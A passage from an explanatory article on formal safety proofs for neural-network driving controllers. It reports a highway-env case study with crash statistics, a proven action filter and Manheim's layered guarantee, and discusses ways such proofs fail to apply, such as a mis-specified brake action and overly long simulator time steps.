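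Both networks they examined failed this check. They trained the first in highway-env, a widely used driving simulator, with its ordinary traffic, in which the car in front rarely brakes hard. For the second, they added frequent emergency braking and started most runs from viable states. The first network's check covered two cars and the second's covered up to five, so the numbers of regions are not directly comparable.

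| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random tests with the front car braking | 996 | 0 |
| Regions with forbidden actions | about 14,900 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, front car braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Time to find the regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

The second network completed a thousand random test runs without a crash. This supports a failure share below 0.7 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, which still leaves room for the thousands of dangerous regions that a search aimed at the formula found in under two hours. But this network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and search time grows exponentially with network size.

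The filter worked much better. With either form, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 runs in which the front car braked, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The network's faults matter far less when a proven formula limits which of its actions the car may take.

### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim defends this kind of proof against critics who doubt that formal methods can deal with the physical world. He accepts that every such proof is conditional, showing only that the car will not crash in a given situation if Newtonian physics is correct.

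Manheim proposes a layered safety guarantee. A formally verified operating-system kernel rules out certain software faults, and simple, proven code restricts the driving network to actions that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows. Engineers then measure how often the sensors fail and include these rates in the calculation. The result is an upper limit on the probability that the car causes a crash, as long as other road users follow the rules. Manheim later added exceptions for lightning strikes, meteors, and pedestrians who step out where the car can't avoid them.

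The layered design is sensible, but its sensor failure rates are subject to the same problems as other statistical tests. A camera's measured failure rate is an average over the test conditions, and the rate at dusk or in snow may be much higher. If the same fog affects two sensors, adding the second helps less than the product of their failure rates suggests.

A proof can fail to apply even inside a simulator. Prebet and colleagues found that the "brake" action of the networks supplied with their case study did not match its written specification. It lowered a target speed by 5 m/s instead of applying the brakes, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s. The proof was correct for the specification but did not apply to the software, so the researchers had to train new networks with a different setting.

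Some simulated crashes also began in states the proof counts as safe, even though the car braked at once. The simulator's time steps were too long, and these crashes disappeared with shorter steps. A wrong assumption about tyre grip would be harder to dismiss, because the real car would then crash.

A car can monitor some of the assumptions while it drives. One filter that Prebet and colleagues used normally checks whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and applies the formula only when they do. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched off the filter in most states. The researchers replaced the check with a looser one, which tests only whether the current state is viable according to the proof.
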